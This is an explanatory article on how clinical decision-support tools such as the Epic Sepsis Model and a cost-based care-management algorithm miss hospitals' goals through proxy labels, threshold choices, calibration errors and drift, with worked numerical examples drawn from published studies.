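# How deployed AI tools drift from what institutions need, with evidence from clinical decision support

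## What clinical decision support is and how a hospital's goal becomes an alert

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, risk scores or advice during care. The first such systems date from the 1970s. They were time-consuming to use, connected poorly with other hospital software and often served only academic purposes, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020). Today the software often runs inside the electronic health record or the order-entry screens where doctors prescribe drugs and request tests. A hospital adopts it to achieve a result, such as fewer deaths from sepsis, which is organ failure caused by infection. The software computes something narrower, such as how closely a patient's vital signs and blood tests resemble those of earlier patients with sepsis.

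The oldest tools apply fixed rules. Specialists write IF-THEN statements, and the software checks them against the chart. For example, if a doctor orders a drug that is dangerous to combine with one the patient already takes, a warning appears on the order screen. Sutton and colleagues count drug-safety warnings among the most widespread forms of decision support. Someone has to update the rules as practice changes, and a rule can only act on what staff have recorded. Sutton and colleagues describe software that reminded doctors to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen, which raises the risk of infection. The reminder depended on an entry in the patient's problem list, but 71% of patients whose records mentioned a splenectomy had no such entry.

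Predictive scores come from statistical models. Developers give a computer the records of past patients, labelled by whether they had the condition, and it finds which combinations of age, vital signs, test results and treatments went with the condition. Epic, the market leader in US hospital records, sells such a model for sepsis. At the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the north-eastern United States, the model's second version gave every adult in the hospital a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

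Language-model assistants take in written notes and return written comments. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studies one called AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Whenever a clinician finishes a field such as diagnosis or medications, the record system sends the draft and a summary of the relevant guidelines to a general-purpose language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a check mark and yellow as a bell that the clinician may ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. In one visit, a red comment helped a clinician spot and remove an unnecessary antibiotic. Penda's earlier rule-based reminders, together with other quality work, raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, but the reminders covered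 only some common conditions.

Many hospitals get these tools from the company that already supplies their records. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. About two-thirds used predictive AI, and 74% of those had models from their record vendor. Many also bought models from other companies (68%) or developed their own (55%). A hospital that uses a vendor's model also adopts many of the vendor's decisions. For example, Mass General Brigham retrained Epic's model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters, but Epic had already chosen the model's structure and inputs.

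### From the goal to the patient

A prediction can affect a patient only when someone acts on it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that designers should treat the prediction, the decision it informs and the resulting outcome as one problem. Adding the hospital's goal at the start gives a sequence of eight links, and at each one something easier to record or count can replace that goal.

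| Link | In a hospital that wants fewer sepsis deaths | What can take the goal's place |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional goal | Fewer patients die of sepsis | A good result on the sepsis measure that the hospital must report |
| Target | Which patients will develop sepsis in the next few hours | All sepsis, including cases that staff would have treated just as early without help |
| Label | A worsening organ-failure score, plus antibiotics and blood cultures | A doctor's suspicion of infection |
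| Score | A number from 0 to 100 | Resemblance to past patients with the label |
| Threshold | The score at or above which the software warns someone | A statistical optimum that ignores the harm of a missed case |
| Alert | A message to a nurse or doctor | The number of messages sent |
| Clinician's action | Examining the patient and starting treatment | Fast antibiotics, whether or not the patient has an infection |
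| Patient's outcome | The patient survives or dies | The death rate among patients with a sepsis billing code, which falls if staff start coding milder cases |

Liu and colleagues write the usual rule for acting on a risk score as "intervene if R(X) > t", where R(X) is the predicted risk for a patient with characteristics X and t is the threshold. This rule directs help to the patients at highest risk and assumes that they would benefit most, which may not be true. To choose patients by benefit, a hospital would need to estimate Y(1) − Y(0), the difference between a patient's outcome with the intervention and without it.

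Two decisions illustrate the difference between predicting an outcome and estimating the benefit of acting. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella works if it rains and has no effect on the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know if the patient will do better with it than without it. Sepsis alerts are more like the doctor's decision. A patient with a very high score may already be in intensive care on antibiotics, where another warning adds nothing, while an alert about someone at moderate risk on a quiet ward could matter a great deal. But benefit is much harder to estimate than risk, because no one can observe how the same patient would have fared both with and without the intervention.

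Better recorded decisions may also fail to improve patients' outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult in which diagnoses and treatment plans were better documented, but treatment failures did not fall significantly.

### Measuring accuracy on a ward of 1,000 patients

Developers and vendors usually describe a predictive tool by its accuracy, which has several measures. In an invented ward of 1,000 patients, 40 have sepsis. The tool flags 24 of them, so its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is 60%. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, is 83%. The other 17% of the 960 patients without sepsis produce about 163 false alarms. Staff therefore receive about 187 alerts, of which 24 are correct, so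 the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 13%. A nurse who answers every alert will examine nearly eight patients for each one with sepsis.

Rarity causes most of the trouble here, as the formula shows:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition, which is 4% on this ward. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) applies the formula to sudden deterioration on general wards, which it puts at about 2 cases per 100 patient-days. At that rate, even a score with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity is right in only about two alerts out of three. If specificity drops to 96%, it is right in one out of three. The invented ward is not a pessimistic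 case. At one threshold, Epic's second model flagged 21% of encounters at Mass General Brigham, and 11.4% of those alerts were right.

Vendors and researchers most often quote the AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The ward has 40 × 960 = 38,400 pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, so an AUROC of 0.80 means that the patient with sepsis has the higher score in 30,720 of them. The AUROC does not depend on prevalence. Romero-Brufau and colleagues show the consequence with two made-up scores. One has an AUROC of 0.93 and, at a sensitivity of 85%, produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, of which about 11% are right. The other, which many wards would prefer, has an AUROC of only 0.88, but at a sensitivity of 70% it produces six alerts a day, of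 which 30% are right.

Some researchers conclude that the AUROC can mislead hospitals choosing an early warning score. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject this criticism in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, arguing that the AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients and that nobody should expect it to measure anything else. But they also say that no AUROC value is high enough to label a model useful. Under either view, a hospital deciding whether to buy a model needs to know how many alerts it will produce and how many of them will be right.

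A model can also rank patients well but predict risks that are too high or too low. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, 10 in 100 of the patients it puts at 10% have or develop the condition. On the invented ward, the predicted risks should average 4%. Dividing every prediction by 100 would make every patient appear safe without changing the AUROC.

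A less extreme error in estimated risk can still nearly double the number of people selected for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart-disease risk that ranked two million patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The other model overestimated risk and would select 206. Clinicians can also mistake a score for a probability when it isn't meant as one, for example by reading a score of 60 from Epic's second model as a 60% risk of sepsis.

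### Misspecified objectives and inaccurate models

All these measures compare the tool with its label, the recorded value that developers train or test it to predict. Someone has to construct the label for sepsis, because health records contain no entry that shows definitively who had it. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. It requires a rise of at least two points in a score of organ failure, together with suspected or confirmed infection. They treated antibiotics and blood cultures close together in time as a sign of suspected infection. Sepsis-3 does not specify when sepsis begins, so some researchers date it from the organ failure, some from the suspicion of infection, and others from whichever came first.

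Cohen and colleagues trained three types of model on each reading of the sepsis definition, using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. The weakest model on the most favourable reading reached an AUROC of 0.844, while the strongest model on the least favourable reading reached 0.829. The team dropped anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of arrival, so each reading excluded different patients, which explained much of the difference. Someone comparing two published figures could therefore mistake the effect of a different definition for that of a better model.

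Dutta and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared the same scores from a single model with three definitions of sepsis in 198,494 hospital encounters. Sepsis-3 identified sepsis in 2.9% of encounters (AUROC 0.89), a definition for public-health surveillance in 2.0% (0.85), and one based on the federal quality-reporting measure in 1.2% (0.94). The model ranked patients best under the reporting definition, but at every threshold a larger share of its alerts was correct under Sepsis-3, which counts more patients as septic. None of the three definitions was designed to identify the patients whose lives an earlier warning would save.

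A misspecified objective is a target or measure of success that people can meet without achieving the institutional goal. Suppose the invented ward replaces its tool with one that flags all 40 patients with the Sepsis-3 label and nobody else. Its AUROC is 1, and every alert is correct by that label. But the label requires antibiotics and cultures, so a doctor must have suspected infection in each of the 40. If the alerts arrive no earlier than that suspicion, treatment starts when it would have started anyway and just as many patients die. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected has no label, so an alert about that patient would count as a false alarm.

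An inaccurate model may have a target that suits the hospital but predict it badly, and more data or a better algorithm may help. When the objective is misspecified, those remedies make the tool better at predicting the wrong outcome. According to Liu and colleagues, developers end up with misspecified objectives by searching the available data for an outcome to predict and going ahead if a model predicts it accurately enough, before anyone has asked what the institution is trying to improve.

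A tool built on an imperfect label can still be useful. At the threshold where 11.4% of alerts were correct, Epic's second model reached the alert score a median of 3.4 hours before the onset of sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition. A few hours could be enough to save a patient, but whether the alert makes that difference depends on what clinicians would have done without it, which accuracy figures don't measure.

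### Gaps at launch and gaps that grow

Some tools don't meet a hospital's needs even when they are first deployed. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) describes one cause: managers set the tool's target early to suit priorities such as long-term savings, while frontline staff need help with immediate decisions. The evidence comes from fieldwork on a fall-prevention programme in England, 22 studies of tools in use, and workshops with practitioners, so it shows how these mismatches arise but not how common they are.

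Differences between hospitals can have the same effect. If the tool from the invented ward were used unchanged in a ward where only 10 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, and its sensitivity and specificity held, it would catch six of the 10 and raise about 168 false alarms. Only about 3% of its alerts would be right.

Drift is a gap that widens over time. In their paper on calibration, Van Calster and colleagues attribute such drift to new referral patterns, health policies and treatments, which change the patient population that a model scores. The measurements can change too. Reinmund and colleagues cite a hospital that altered the sensitivity of its troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, while it was introducing a warning system for deteriorating patients, so the new results no longer matched the scale the model was designed to use.

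A hospital can check for a launch-day gap with a silent trial, in which the model scores live patients but clinicians do not see the results. Detecting drift requires repeated measurement. Dutta and colleagues did both at Mass General Brigham, recalculating the AUROC every week during a silent trial of nearly six months, and detected no drift. A steady AUROC means that the model kept ranking patients equally well against the same label, but it would be just as steady if the label had been wrong from the start.

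## When the tool predicts a stand-in for what matters

Hospitals often have no record of the outcome they care about, so developers train the model to predict a proxy outcome, a recorded quantity used in its place. The best-documented case comes from a US programme for patients with complex health needs, where the proxy was the cost of patients' care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access that outside researchers rarely get to the algorithm's inputs, the label it predicted, its scores and the patients' later health.

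### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

High-risk care management programs give patients with several serious illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary-care appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get it. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used one year of each patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment. It asked the primary-care doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider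 whether the programme would help.

Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends on what doctors record, so the researchers also compared test results. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

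The same scores predicted costs accurately. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The disparity arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, including transport, the demands of jobs and child care, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

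Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. Here A is cost and B is health. A developer who checks the algorithm against cost, the label it was trained to predict, finds that it works about equally well for both groups.

To estimate the disparity's effect, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

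The second figure, the widely quoted 46.5%, is best read as a measure of how unequal the ranking was. No hospital could expect to reach it by installing a better model, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients actually had in the year being predicted, which no model knows in advance. The simulation also moved only Black patients in and White patients out, so sicker White patients below the cut-off stayed there.

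Doctors made the final enrolment decisions and could have corrected the scores, but there is little evidence that they did. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

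### What happened when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, again without race, and changed only the label. The first model predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%, based on records kept out of training.

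| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others, so any of the three could have passed an ordinary accuracy review. But the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with the last model as with the first. The 26.7% figure is also a more realistic guide than 46.5% to what a new label can achieve, because it comes from a model that made its predictions in advance.

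The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some of that reduction reflects how the researchers measured bias, since they counted illnesses and the new label included health. The two teams planned to put a better version into a future release, but they did not report whether any patient's health improved.

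The company was more defensive in public. Government Technology, a news outlet, identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group. New York's insurance and health regulators told the company to either show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost". According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, the company added that the algorithm was only one of many data elements. The claim about cost was true but did not address the regulators' complaint about discrimination.

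### Why better prediction of cost does not help

Suppose Ruth and Helen are equally ill. Ruth lives far from the clinic and cannot easily take time off work, so she gets less care. Her care costs $8,000 a year, while Helen's costs $10,000. A programme enrols everyone whose predicted cost is $9,000 or more. If the model predicts both costs perfectly, the programme enrols Helen and leaves Ruth out.

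A cruder model that uses only the two women's illnesses does better here. It cannot tell them apart, so its best prediction for both is the average, $9,000. That is wrong by $1,000 for each woman, but both get a place. When the developers add last year's spending to the inputs, the errors fall to zero and Ruth loses her place. Lowering the cut-off to $8,000 would give it back to her, but would also admit people who are less ill than she is and find it easier to see a doctor.

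*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) found the same pattern in a synthetic version of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential records. The researchers trained two models to predict future cost, one on 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. Whatever the size of the programme, the model with fewer inputs selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

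When a model is trained to predict a proxy, adding an input can make it worse at predicting the true outcome. This happens when, among patients who are alike on every other input, the added input rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. (This version of the result applies when the model's prediction is linear in that input.) For example, suppose two people have identical diagnoses on record, but one sees doctors far more often. She will probably cost more next year, but she may be the healthier of the two, because doctors have had more chances to find whatever is wrong with her. A model that includes how often she visits will predict her cost better and her illness worse.

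In the synthetic data, the choice of inputs changed how much harm the proxy did, which matters to a hospital that cannot get a better label. This qualifies well-known advice from Obermeyer and colleagues, quoted in Manski (2021), *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*. They tell developers to concentrate on what an algorithm predicts and not on its inputs, because a model trained to predict a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. The advice is right that the problem starts with the choice of what to predict.

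### Three faults in a label

Cost is the wrong label for illness because it measures a different property. Obermeyer and colleagues call the resulting error label-choice bias. In their guidance, they report that algorithms that predict the wrong target are "far more common" than algorithms that predict the right one but do so inaccurately for some groups. The remedy is to choose a label closer to the goal, and the experiments using chronic conditions as the label show that this can work with data a hospital already has.

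A label can also measure the right thing but be recorded unevenly. For example, only people who see a doctor are diagnosed with diabetes. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a model that predicts a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes from age, race or ethnicity, and body-mass index. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, and the error was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Adding more diagnosis records would reproduce the error, but it could be detected by giving blood tests to a sample of people, whether or not a doctor suspected diabetes.

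Uneven recording affects a model's inputs as well. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that health data measure both outcomes and inputs imperfectly, and that algorithms can magnify these errors. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model whose predictors included colon-cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with stroke, but they identify people who use a lot of health care, who are also more likely to have a stroke recorded when they have one.

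The hardest fault to repair is a label that is accurate and complete but reflects the treatment patients received. Hospitals count deaths reliably, for example, but whether patients die depends on how ill they were and on the care they received.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was for hospitals to admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. A less accurate system, which produced readable rules, found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

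Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate down. According to a conference abstract on the same work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help faster.

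As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5 in 100 asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 in 100 die without it. If the recorded patients received intensive care, a perfect model of recorded deaths would predict a 5% risk for asthma patients, well below the death rate of about 11% among all patients in one of the project's datasets. A hospital that followed the model would send asthma patients home, and 15 more in every 100 would die than under the old practice.

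The project never used the neural networks on patients. The team knew several ways to correct the asthma error, but they rejected the networks because nobody could inspect them for similar errors that the rules had not revealed. The networks might, for example, have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team used logistic regression instead, where they could see and change the weight on asthma. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to data from 14,199 of the project's patients. It again showed lower risk for people with asthma, and also for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected this was because these patients, too, may get earlier and more aggressive care.

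Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this fault target specification bias, a mismatch between the outcome as decision-makers define it and the outcome as the labels represent it. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone received the same care, but the labels, though accurate, recorded who died under the care they actually received.

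A better label cannot fully fix this, because the deaths that doctors wanted to predict never took place. A hospital could record them only by withholding intensive care from people with asthma, which would be unethical. Collecting more data from the same hospital does not help either, since its doctors treat new asthma patients the same way. The repairs that Caruana and colleagues describe all rely on outside knowledge. Setting the weight on asthma to zero assumes that asthma makes no difference, but doctors believe it does. Making the weight positive requires deciding how large it should be, which cannot be determined from the records.

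An AUROC of 0.86 describes a model's performance under existing treatment, so a hospital that changes treatment in response to the score can no longer rely on that figure. This holds on either side of a disagreement, partly about words, over what accuracy means. One could say that a model is accurate if it matches what happens, and that it shouldn't be faulted for failing to predict what would have happened under different care. Tal argues that accuracy should refer to the quantity of interest, because labels are only a means of getting at it.

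Better-chosen labels have the same problem. Whether a chronic condition flares up during the year depends partly on the care a patient receives, including care from the care-management programme itself. Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks to rule out a large effect of the programme on their health measures. Even so, those measures, like a sepsis score, showed how ill patients were and not who would benefit most from help.

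### Agreement with experts and full appointment books

Expert opinion can also serve as a proxy. Specialists at a single New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, trained IBM's Watson for Oncology to rank treatment options for people with cancer. Hospitals elsewhere then judged it largely by concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendations matched those of their own doctors. High concordance shows that two groups of doctors would choose similar treatments, but not that patients live longer when doctors use the software. A tool that always agreed with the local doctors would never change a decision. Low concordance is just as hard to interpret, because the software or the local doctors may be wrong, or the recommended drug may be unavailable or too expensive in that country.

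Tal describes how the science of measurement handles a similar problem. The definition of a second assumes a caesium atom that nothing disturbs, a condition no real clock meets, so even the best atomic clocks have small errors. When physicists calibrate an ordinary clock against one of them, they estimate those errors and include them in the result, rather than attributing every mismatch to the ordinary clock. Doing the same for a cancer tool would mean finding out how often the specialists' own choices fall short of the best treatment, which requires data on what happened to patients.

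Another proxy is the share of appointment slots a clinic uses, which stands in for its goal of providing care to more people. Missed appointments leave staff idle, so some clinics predict which patients will not come and book a second person into the same slot. Suppose ten patients with separate appointments each have a 40% chance of not coming, and the prediction is exactly right. Without double-booking, the clinic uses six of the ten slots. If it adds a second patient to each slot and all of those patients come, it uses all ten. But in six of the slots, two people arrive at once, and either one has to wait or both have a hurried visit.

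Those crowded slots go to the patients with the highest predicted risk of missing an appointment. Many of them may face the same obstacles with transport, work and child care that lowered spending on Black patients in the care-management study. If long waits discourage them from coming back, they will miss more appointments, which will seem to confirm the model's predictions. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for cases where a label leaves out things people care about, which here would include the wait. The same prediction could help patients if the clinic used it to offer them a lift or a telephone appointment.

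*AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes a hospital-efficiency model with a similar flaw. The model predicted how long patients would stay so that case managers could help those with short expected stays leave promptly and free their beds. It was never used, but it would have directed case managers away from patients from poorer neighbourhoods because those patients tended to stay longer.

### When a proxy is good enough

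Developers have good reasons to use proxies. Insurance claims already record the cost of every insured patient's care in dollars, whereas illness has no single scale, so someone has to decide whether three mild conditions are worse than one severe one. Predicting cost was also standard practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including the one that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, it judged them all by how well they predicted cost.

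Ranking patients by predicted cost also finds far more illness than choosing them at random. In the label experiments, the 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, three and a half times their share. The top 3% under the model trained on chronic conditions had 14.8%, nearly five times their share. A health system with no usable record of illness would therefore still help more sick people by ranking patients on cost.

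Sometimes the proxy is the real goal. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) distinguishes developers who use cost to find patients in need from those who want to find expensive patients to reduce spending. Cost is a suitable label for the second purpose, as it would be for an insurer setting next year's budget. This partly justifies the care-management programme's use of cost, since saving money was one of its aims. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes do not lower costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost would therefore have been a better label than total cost, even for saving money.

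When the proxy differs from the goal, its errors must be unrelated to anything the model uses. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this for a simple case. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy and S the difference between them, so that Y′ = Y + S. If S is independent of the inputs X, then

E[Y′ | X] = E[Y | X] + E[S]

The left side is the best possible prediction of the proxy. It equals the best prediction of the true outcome plus a constant, so both predictions rank patients in the same order, and adding inputs improves both. Random billing mistakes would satisfy this condition. It fails for Ruth and Helen because S depends on access to care, which past spending reveals. If $9,000 represents the need they share, S is −$1,000 for Ruth and +$1,000 for Helen.

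A proxy must also keep the same relation to the goal from year to year. Tal gives the example of kitchen scales. Manufacturers calibrate them with metal weights because the weights have a stable and well-understood relation to the official definition of the kilogram. Cost lacks that stability, since it changes when an insurer renegotiates prices or a clinic closes. If treatment affects the label, as it did for the pneumonia patients, the proxy is safe only for decisions that leave that treatment in place.

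The proxy alone isn't enough to check these conditions, so the hospital needs to measure the real outcome in at least some patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it in a small group when measuring everyone would cost too much. That group may be too small to train a new model, but it can be large enough to show whether patients with the same score are equally ill.

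## Sepsis prediction and the gap between vendor and hospital results

Outside researchers found the error in the care-management algorithm because they obtained a vendor's scores and labels. A sepsis model is easier to test, since the software already scores every patient in a hospital that has installed it. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals adopted after its release in 2018, has a long record of such tests. The first version combined weighted inputs, such as age, test results and drug orders, into a score from 0 to 100. Epic developed it with data from about 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 at three sites.

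### The first version at Michigan

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospitalisations at their medical centre. About 7% involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold score of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 18% of hospitalisations and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, so staff would need to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis.

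Most of the correct alerts would have changed little, because the patients received timely antibiotics anyway. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843 involved sepsis, and in only 183 of those 843 did the patient not receive antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have answered 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, suspected two faults in the label. Epic counted every case that a hospital billed as sepsis, but billing practices differ between hospitals and between departments. It also dated the start of sepsis from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model trained on that label learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, so it is little help with the cases they miss.

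A third possible problem was that the inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order raises the score too late for the warning to provide new information. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for the first version's poor results, along with its labels and its limited ability to work in new hospitals.

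Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong" and that the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Both AUROCs could therefore be correct, each under its own definition of sepsis. But a hospital that buys the model to start treatment earlier needs to know how well it predicts sepsis that clinicians have not yet started treating.

Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. Epic was right that a higher threshold would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms, but it would also miss more than 67% of cases. The AUROC would stay at 0.63 because it does not depend on any one threshold. Epic's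 better argument was that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients, whom staff might have missed. Whether finding them justifies nearly 7,000 alerts is a value judgement.

### Scores that came after the doctor's suspicion

Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 2 p.m. and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At 2:15 the software processes the orders and raises the patient's sepsis score. At 4 p.m. a blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, and she now meets the definition of sepsis. If researchers count every score before 4 p.m., the model appears to have given almost two hours' warning, although the doctor acted before the score rose.

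Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the first version's accuracy came from scores like this one. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis, and took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off points. The last cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate blood test, which was the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

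| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at a score of 6 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The 0.87 is not a valid measure of early warning because it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. Kamran and colleagues note that some other institutions had reported strong results by counting scores this way. The 0.62 matches the result of the earlier Michigan study. The 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the four orders before the patient met the definition of sepsis, so the last row describes the usual situation.

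The Epic model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, possibly because the model relied on clinicians' decisions or because it had less data earlier in the stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the definition of sepsis. To separate the two explanations, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, without current orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If having less data hurt both models equally, it accounts for about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop, and the loss of clues from clinicians accounts for the other 0.06. This rough split suggests that removing orders from the inputs would not have been enough to make the first version of the Epic model a good early warning.

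The cut-off only approximates when doctors began to suspect sepsis. They request lactate tests and give fluids for other reasons too, and some may order a test without being sure enough to treat. The AUROC also depended on which order was used, at 0.61 for scores before fluids and 0.53 for scores before blood cultures. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had reported benefits for patients. Such studies address patient outcomes, which a tool could in principle improve by prompting staff to act on a suspicion they already had.

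Timing was also the main weakness in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments there. Over the whole hospital stay, 31.4% of the visits with an alert also involved sepsis. When the researchers required sepsis to begin within six hours after the alert, the figure was 7.6%, and the alerts caught only 14.7% of cases. In half of the visits with both sepsis and an alert, the alert came after the sepsis had started, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

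### What the second version fixed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, used the Sepsis-3 definition as its label and allowed each hospital to retrain the model on its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it in four health systems that had retrained it: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. The study covered 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. To compare the sites, the researchers used the score threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

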